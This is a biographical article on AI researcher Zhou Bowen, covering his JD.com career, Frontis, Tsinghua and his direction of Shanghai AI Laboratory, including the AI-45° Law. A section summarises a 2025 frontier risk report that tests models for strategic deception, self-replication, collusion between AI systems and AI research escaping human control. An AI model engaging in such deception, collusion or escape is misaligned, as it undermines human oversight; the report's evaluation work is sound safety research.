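On 6 December 2019 JD.com merged its cloud, AI and internet-of-things units and put Zhou in charge, and on 10 December it made him chairman of a new technology committee, according to Chen Juan's *JD Group VP Zhou Bowen Adds Leadership of New Tech Committee* (2019). The committee was JD.com's highest body for technical decisions, and its members were senior scientists and the vice presidents responsible for technology. Zhou told Tencent News (2020) that it could set a policy itself or take up a request from one of the businesses. On 5 March 2020 the company made JD Cloud & AI its fourth core business, alongside retail, logistics and the financial technology company JD Digits.

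Liu had told investors in November 2019 that technology services would be an important source of revenue and profit growth over the next five years. The business was tiny when Zhou joined. Lin (2017) reported in *Microsoft China Veteran Poached by JD.com in Cloud-Services Coup* that JD.com's share of the Chinese cloud market was too small for the research firm IDC to rank, while Alibaba had about 40%. By 2019, according to JD.com, it was among the country's ten largest providers of basic cloud computing, and its cloud, AI and internet-of-things business had grown more than 500% in a year, though the company did not give the revenue. During the coronavirus outbreak of early 2020, Zhou's unit released 16 products, some of them free, such as video conferencing for more than 3,000 companies. This showed that the unit could build products quickly but did not establish whether it could make money.

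The best financial figure comes from a 2021 stock-exchange filing, *Entry into Definitive Agreements to Spin Off JD Cloud & AI Business*, in which JD.com valued the business and certain other assets at about 15.7 billion yuan. That is substantial for a unit that IDC had not ranked in 2017, but it is not a market price, because JD.com agreed it with a company it partly owned, in exchange for shares. The figure also does not separate the business from the other assets or indicate its profit.

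### The merger and Zhou's departure

The filing announced the end of JD Cloud & AI as a separate business. JD.com had said on 30 December 2020 that it planned to move its cloud and AI work into JD Digits, and it completed the transfer on 31 March 2021, sixteen months after Liu's forecast to investors. JD Digits became JD Technology, in which JD.com held about 42%, and JD.com no longer included the unit's results in its own.

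Zhou remained chair of the technology committee but no longer ran most of the business. Techlife reported that he now answered to Li Yayun, JD Technology's chief executive, instead of to Liu, and that the cloud business went to Gao Liqiang, a former Oracle sales executive. Zhou led one of JD Technology's 15 groups. Yang calls it the Foundational Technology Division and describes its work as long-term research and development in AI, big data, blockchain and security. She presents the division as proof of JD.com's commitment to technology and does not mention that Zhou's responsibilities had shrunk.

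On 16 November 2021, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported that Zhou had resigned and planned to start an AI company. Pandaily's *JD.com* repeated the report in English and noted that JD.com's internal system still listed him as president of JD Cloud & AI. In his own list of posts, the job ends at the start of that month.

Six months later, *Former Head of JD.Com’s AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University* (Xu, 2022) still called the plan for a company a rumour, but it was true. It is less certain why Zhou left. The loss of the cloud business is an obvious possible reason, though he does not seem to have given it publicly. He was one of many scientists who left large Chinese technology companies. Chen Qiaohui, writing about these departures, reported an industry view that the companies had overestimated the technology's value and underestimated how hard it was to put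 into use.

### Six principles of trustworthy AI

Zhou's earliest known writing on AI safety dates from his time at JD.com. In *Trustworthy AI* (Zhou, 2020), a short article from January 2020, he listed six qualities that AI should have and divided them into social responsibilities and technical challenges. The World Economic Forum published a version titled *3 reasons not to panic about artificial intelligence*. In October 2021, he and seven colleagues at JD.com gave a different list in a long survey, *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021).

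| | Zhou's article, 2020 | The survey, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Robustness, reproducibility, explainability | Robustness, reproducibility, explainability, transparency, generalisation |
| Social or ethical | Fairness, accountability, value alignment | Fairness, accountability, privacy |

A robust system copes with errors, unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks. Reproducibility means other people can repeat an experiment and get the same result, and explainability means people can understand how a model reached its decision. Accountability requires the people behind a system to justify its design and use. Value alignment usually means making an AI system act according to human values. The survey has no separate heading for value alignment and mentions human values mainly under accountability.

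Yang wrote that Zhou "proposed" the six principles in 2019, but Zhou did not present them as his own invention. In the 2020 article he wrote that there was "already consensus in the international community" about them, and he said the same at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, according to Kidron's *JD is among the Few Companies Able to Provide Internet Infrastructure*. Sina Technology's *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020) reported that he presented the same list at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November. The consensus can't have been very firm, since his own group changed the list within two years.

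In June 2019 a national expert committee issued China's principles for AI governance, which called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) published them in English. Techlife lists Zhou as a member of that committee in 2022. If he already belonged to it in 2019, he may have helped write the principles.

The 2020 article has little detail on how JD.com applied the principles. Zhou wrote that the company's research on customer-service dialogue stressed fairness and value alignment, but he gave no example. He had sounded less cautious two years earlier, when he told Celia Chen that nobody could enter JD.com's unstaffed shops without a face scan and that bad behaviour there would hurt a person's credit score. In the article, he also argued that society could benefit from AI while working out how to regulate it. He wrote that Ford launched the Model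 T in 1908 and the United States did not regulate seat belts until some 60 years later, yet people still benefited from cars. The comparison is perhaps unfortunate, since many people died in cars during those years. It also fits awkwardly with his later AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability.

In the much more substantial survey, Li and colleagues argued that developers usually judge a system by its accuracy, and that improving one other quality at a single stage will not make it trustworthy. They described what developers can do during data preparation, algorithm design, development, deployment and management. To make a system robust, for example, developers can clean the training data, choose an algorithm that resists attacks, and watch for anomalies once the system is in use.

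Li and colleagues also showed that some of the goals conflict, even within a single principle. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. One definition of fairness, called independence, requires the company to hire the same proportion of each group. Another, called separation, requires it to treat equally qualified men and women alike. If the company hires all the qualified applicants and only them, it satisfies separation but violates independence, because it hires 50% of the men and 30% of the women. If it hires only 30 of the qualified men to make the proportions equal, it violates separation, because it hires 60% of the qualified men and all of the qualified women. In this example, the company can satisfy both definitions only if it ignores qualifications.

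Zhou is the last of the survey's eight authors and its corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper. Both positions usually go to the senior member of a group. Bo Li, the first author, probably did more of the writing. Zhou has no known earlier paper on AI safety, although SummaRuNNer, his 2016 summariser, let users see why it had chosen a sentence.

### Tsinghua University

Tsinghua University announced on 30 May 2022 that it had made Zhou a tenured professor of electronic engineering and Huiyan Chair Professor. Techlife took the news to mean that he might prefer "the quiet academic world" to starting a business, though his company was already about six months old.

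At Tsinghua he directs the Center for Collaborative and Cognitive Interaction Intelligence, or C3I. The university lists four research groups there. The first works on foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and studies how reinforcement learning (training by reward) can help them cope with unfamiliar tasks. The second works on understanding and generating images and video, and uses language models to analyse proteins. The third develops models that control robots and computers or work together. The fourth uses AI to propose and check hypotheses in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. The groups cover far more than the speech and text processing on which he built his career, and the work on science is close to what he later took up in Shanghai.

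### Frontis

Zhou founded Frontis, called Xianyuan Technology (衔远科技) in Chinese, in December 2021. It set out to help manufacturers and brands decide what to make. Its main platform, ForeSight CIP, uses generative AI at each step of product development, from finding out what customers want to planning, design, testing and launch. ProductGPT, which runs on the platform, lets users do this work in conversation. A team planning a new kettle might ask what buyers dislike about existing ones and then ask for designs that avoid those faults.

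The idea resembled one from Zhou's time at JD.com, when he told Yang that he wanted to help manufacturers identify their customers and the products that suited them best. Frontis recruited its founding team from JD.com and other large technology companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Microsoft and IBM.

On 1 March 2023, *AI Firm Xianyuan Technology Bags Hundreds of Millions of CNY* (Ji, 2023) reported that the company had raised hundreds of millions of yuan in an angel round (a startup's first outside funding), led by Qiming Venture Capital and joined by Matrix Partners. Ji also described ForeSight CIP as the world's first platform of its kind, apparently in the company's own words, but did not compare it with any other.

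The round came three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investors were looking for Chinese companies that worked on language models. Zhou had started Frontis a year before ChatGPT's release, so he was not simply following a trend. *Dialogue丨Zhou Bowen* (2023), an interview from that July about applying large general models in specific industries, describes him as more excited than he had been for a long time. The size of the round shows that investors believed in him, but no public sales figures or customer results show whether the product worked.

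It is unclear what Frontis does in 2026. Zhou's page at Tsinghua University still lists him as its founder from December 2021 to "now", alongside his directorship in Shanghai, but does not show whether he still manages the company or owns shares in it. This matters because he now runs a state-backed laboratory that develops AI models, and its decisions could benefit a private company that sells AI services.

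## Directing Shanghai AI Laboratory since 2024, and his honours

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory on 11 July 2020 at the closing ceremony of the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports more than 30 billion yuan of investment deals at the same ceremony, but the deals it lists were investment funds and company projects, not funding for the laboratory. The *Profile* by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, counts the laboratory among the country's "New R&D Institutes", state-backed bodies that do much of the advanced AI work that large technology companies do in the United States.

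The size of the laboratory's budget is uncertain. labindex's *PJLab*, an entry in an anonymous online directory, estimates 5 to 8 billion yuan a year (about $700 million to $1.1 billion) and more than 30,000 AI chips, but gives no source for either figure. The entry lists Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI company SenseTime as founding partners. In 2025 the laboratory and the city's science commission jointly offered grants for basic research on large models, worth 500,000 yuan per project under the first topic, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research*.

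Some sources refer to Shanghai AI Laboratory as Pujiang Laboratory, which labindex gives as the official name. In July 2026, Huang (2026) introduced Zhou as chief scientist of Pujiang Laboratory in National Business Daily's *浦江实验室首席科学家周伯文*, while other reporters at the same conference called him director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Huang and the other reporters gave the same plans and figures, so both names refer to one institution.

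### Succeeding Tang Xiao'ou

The founding director was Tang Xiao'ou, a computer vision researcher who had co-founded SenseTime. He died in December 2023, according to Leiphone's *上海人工智能实验室*. Zhou took over in 2024, according to his labindex entry. There seems to be no public account of how the laboratory's backers chose him or who ran it in between.

Sources disagree about when he started. His Tsinghua page gives 1 April 2024, while MERICS says he has been in charge "since July". April is more likely, although that date comes from Zhou himself. Xinmin Evening News (2024), in *探索人工智能45°平衡律*, already called him director on 4 July 2024 when reporting his speech at that year's conference. MERICS describes the speech as his inaugural one, so it may have mistaken his first major public appearance for the start of the job. He still held both posts in September 2026, when Jiang Qingling (2026) covered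 another of his speeches for China Science Daily, and there was no news of a change by early December.

### How he runs the laboratory

In mid-2025 the laboratory was recruiting researchers in large models, AI for robots, trustworthy AI, AI for science, and AI systems and data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025). Zhou told Fan and Jiang (2026), in The Paper's *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, that the younger researchers in each field choose an academic committee, which decides what to study, divides up the resources and judges the results. The committees are supposed to ignore academic titles and ask only whether the work solves a real problem. In a traditional Chinese research institute, by contrast, authority passes down from the president through the heads of departments.

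A separate centre supports ideas that most experts doubt or that may well fail. Researchers explain how their idea differs from existing work and why it is at the frontier, without having to write a long application. If the centre accepts the idea, they receive computing power and staff to pursue it alongside their main job. A successful idea can become one of the laboratory's main projects or go to industry. Zhou also counts proof that an idea doesn't work as a success, because it saves other researchers from trying it. He said one doctoral student whose idea the centre accepted went on to lead a bigger team than some senior researchers did.

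All this is the director's own description. He did not tell Fan and Jiang how many ideas the centre had supported or how much computing power it could give away, and he did not mention any case of a committee overruling him. The committees may have real freedom within their fields, but the overall direction seems to come from Zhou, who has made scientific research the laboratory's main target.

### The turn to science

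The laboratory calls this programme AGI4S, short for "AGI for Science". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but Zhou's definition is looser. In a speech on 12 September 2026, which 上海科技 published as *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (2026), he said the laboratory had proposed AGI4S in 2024 to describe AI and science improving each other, and that AI did not have to reach AGI first. Scientists get better tools, while AI developers get hard problems and real experimental results to train their models on.

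Zhou summed up his case as "research is the next coding". He told Huang that the usable share of AI-written code had risen from under 5% to over 88% in about eighteen months. Over the same period, the best models' success rate on the Allen Institute's test of complete research tasks had stayed at about 3%, according to Xie (2026), in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*. The laboratory wrote its own test with 100 scientists from ten fields, and most of the best models scored no more than 50 points.

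His explanation is that programmers get quick, clear feedback. A program either passes its tests or fails, often within seconds, and a model can learn from thousands of attempts. A scientific experiment, by contrast, may take weeks and usually fails, and scientists seldom publish the failures. Zhou told Huang that this is also why there has been no second AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's developers had a clear goal and plenty of training data, and few scientific problems offer both.

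Mathematics fits the explanation well because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas researchers in chemistry and biology still have to do experiments. In September Zhou cited the 10,000 AI agents that had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He called the result a proof of "existence and smoothness", the name of the prize problem. But Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that OpenAI's proof showed the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, so the flow does not always stay smooth. In October Leiphone reported that the laboratory's own model, Intern-S2, had helped prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, and that the proof had passed formal verification.

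In 2025 Zhou publicly posed six questions about AI and science. He judged that people were likely to overestimate progress on three of them (the limits of AI, prediction and language) and underestimate it on the others (work across disciplines, verification and new sciences). A year later he said that language, work across disciplines and verification had moved fastest. That makes him right about four of the six so far, though he assessed the progress himself and his predictions for the second group covered ten years.

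### Intern Duanyan

On 17 July 2026, Zhou launched Intern Duanyan (书生·端砚), a platform that is the laboratory's main attempt to give AI faster feedback from experiments. *Shusheng*, the Chinese name of the Intern models, means a scholar, and a *duanyan* is a prized kind of inkstone. The platform replaces a simpler one from 2025 and is so far the main product of the laboratory's "AGI4S Qomolangma Plan", named after Mount Everest. According to Fudan University, Shanghai also uses the plan to share computing power, data and models with other institutions.

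The platform works in a loop. Suppose a biologist wants a faster enzyme. An enzyme is a protein, and one that is 300 amino acids long has 5,700 possible single mutations and about 16 million possible pairs of mutations, far too many to make and test.

1. The AI proposes mutations that might help, using published research and earlier results.
2. It simulates them on a computer, which the laboratory calls a dry experiment, and keeps the most promising.
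3. The platform sends instructions to laboratory equipment, which may be in several cities, to make and test those few proteins in a wet experiment.
4. The measurements, including the failures, go back to the model, which uses them to make better proposals in the next round.

Its underlying design, Mobius, separates stored knowledge from reasoning. Xie compares the knowledge to an encyclopaedia that every part of the system can consult, and the reasoning to experts whom the system calls in when needed. To make the results trustworthy, the platform records each step, has several AI agents check one another's work, and keeps confidential data on local computers where possible.

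Xie reported that a group at Tsinghua University led by Zhang Shuyi used the platform to improve a protein by directed evolution, in which researchers mutate a protein, keep the best versions and repeat. After only two rounds, Xie said, the group had a version that performed 77% better than the best one previously reported in Nature and 50 times better than the natural protein. Some of the important mutations were in a part of the protein that researchers had thought did nothing.

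The 77% is the better measure of what the platform added. If the new protein is 50 times as good as the natural one and 1.77 times as good as the previous best, the previous best was already about 28 times as good as the natural one, so earlier researchers had made most of the improvement. A further 77% in two rounds is still impressive. But Xie does not name the protein or the function the group measured, and the platform was not compared with a team that ran the same number of experiments without it.

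Zhou gave a second example in September, from electrosynthesis, which uses electricity to make chemicals. He said that the field has almost two million possible combinations of process conditions, and that a Wuhan University institute had used Duanyan to cut development time from between five and ten years to one or two. The laboratory had launched Duanyan only two months earlier, so no project could have run on it for a year. The one-to-two-year figure is probably a forecast, or it includes work on the older platform.

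In July the laboratory planned to open Duanyan to scientists worldwide within a month and release a desktop version within two. Zhou said in September that many teams were already using it. He also expected AI to need two or three more big improvements before it could help much with frontier research.

### The AI-45° Law

Zhou has worked on AI safety throughout his time as director, and he had earlier promoted six principles of trustworthy AI at JD.com. His best-known idea is the AI-45° Law, which he presented at the conference in July 2024 and set out that year in *Towards AI-45° Law*, written with Chao Yang, Chaochao Lu and Yingchun Wang. The law requires safety and capability to advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Zhou accepted short departures from the line, but thought a long period below it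 would be dangerous and a long period above it would hold back useful technology. He thought AI was well below the line and called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety. The main objection is that capability and safety have no common scale. Nobody knows how much safer a model should become when its coding score rises by ten points, and changing the units on either axis changes the line's slope. The law is therefore more useful as a slogan about priorities than as a measurement. An alternative is to set separate limits for particular dangers, as the laboratory did in 2025.

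### The frontier risk report

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, assessed leading models for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. They divided each risk into three zones, using a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger.

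| Zone | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and restrict its use |
| Red | Stop developing or releasing it |

None of the tested models crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none had reached that zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. These results apply to the models of mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

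The AI-45° Law still requires judgement under the framework, because someone has to decide where each line goes. But the framework makes that judgement easier to check, since outsiders can repeat a test and dispute a threshold. Zhou's departmental page at Tsinghua University, *Foundational AI theory and core frontier technologies*, describes the report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" without naming any. The report comes from the laboratory's Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, and Zhou is one of many contributors.

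The laboratory was active in AI safety before Zhou arrived. In October 2023 it worked with Tencent and others to set up a committee on AI safety governance within China's national cybersecurity association, according to Leiphone. MERICS credits it with tests of whether language models follow human values, resist deliberate attacks and refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, and with leading China's work on standards for such models. Zhou has become a more prominent spokesman for this work and has given it a memorable principle.

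### Standards and the limits of delegation

Since March 2026 Zhou has had a more direct way to influence policy. That month TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set up a working group on how to measure the risks of the most advanced AI, and he chairs it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Zhou Bowen*, TIME). He is also a vice chairman of the industry ministry's committee on AI standards, according to his Tsinghua page.

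Zhou told Stokel-Walker that the United States and China could cooperate without having the same rules, as long as they shared testing methods and promptly reported incidents to each other. This is more modest than a treaty and perhaps more realistic, since two governments can agree on how to test whether a model will help someone make a weapon while disagreeing about what to do if it does. But companies may be reluctant to tell a foreign rival how their models failed. Zhou also has a conflict of interest, because he directs a laboratory that develops AI models while leading work on the standards for judging them. The conflict would be hard to avoid, since his experience of testing models is presumably one reason TC260 wanted him.

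Zhou told Fan and Jiang that he prefers to compare development and safety to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs a firm foothold. He said people used to see them as a tug-of-war. He thinks AI creates risks as a tool, for example by helping with cyberattacks, and may later create risks as an independent mind. He compared the second kind of risk to a charming tiger cub that may turn on people when it grows up.

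Zhou stated his clearest limit on the use of AI on 17 July 2026, at the close of the conference's main forum. He said that AI can act for people but cannot take responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over agency faster than they can verify AI (Jiemian News, 2026, *AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责*). This limit is stricter than the AI-45° Law and easier to apply. For example, a hospital that cannot check an AI's prescriptions should not let it prescribe alone, however good its advice is on average.

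On the same day, he launched Duanyan, a platform that lets AI give instructions to real laboratory equipment. Zhou acknowledged in September that a mistake with an instrument is much more dangerous than a failed request to another program. The platform's records help people find out afterwards what went wrong. Its other main check, having AI agents review one another, is weaker by his own standard because the agents may share the same faults.

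### Credit for the Intern models

Zhou's departmental page credits two families of models to teams "led by Bowen Zhou". One is Intern-VL, a series that works with both images and text, which the page dates from 2022 to 2025. Zhou spent 2022 and 2023 at Tsinghua and Frontis, so he cannot have led the series from the start as the laboratory's director. Labindex lists Jifeng Dai, a computer vision researcher, as the head of Intern-VL. According to Leiphone, the first model in the wider Intern line was released in November 2021 by SenseTime, the laboratory and three universities, including Tsinghua, which Zhou did not join until 2022.

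The claim is fairer for the later versions, such as InternVL3.5, which came out while Zhou was director. It is fairer still for Intern-S, a series of models for science dated 2025 and 2026 on the page, because the series matches the direction he chose for the laboratory and all of it dates from his time there. Even so, a director sets priorities, raises money and hires people, while others usually design and train the models. The page's wording does not distinguish between these two kinds of leadership.

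### Honours

Of the honours in the table, only the TIME listing has a date and a reason from the organisation that gave it. Zhou's research centre at Tsinghua lists the two fellowships, the State Council allowance and the Wu Wenjun award without dates. The Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance, where he is an affiliate professor, dates the Wu Wenjun award to December 2020, when he was at JD.com. It links the award to his work on self-attention and text generation, but that may be the institute's explanation rather than the judges'.

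None of these biographies mentions a prize from IBM. The closest equivalent is his rank of Distinguished Engineer. The TIME listing is journalists' judgement of his influence in 2026, mainly through TC260, rather than a scientific award.

| Honour | Awarding body | Year | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguished Engineer (a rank) | IBM | Not given | Not given |
| Wu Wenjun Award for Outstanding Contribution to Artificial Intelligence | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) | 2020 | Work on self-attention and language generation, according to Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance |
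| IEEE Fellow | IEEE, an international engineering association | Not given | Not given |
| CAAI Fellow | CAAI | Not given | Not given |
| Special allowance for experts | State Council of China | Not given | Not given |
| TIME100 AI | TIME | 2026 | A central role in deciding how to measure the risks of frontier AI |
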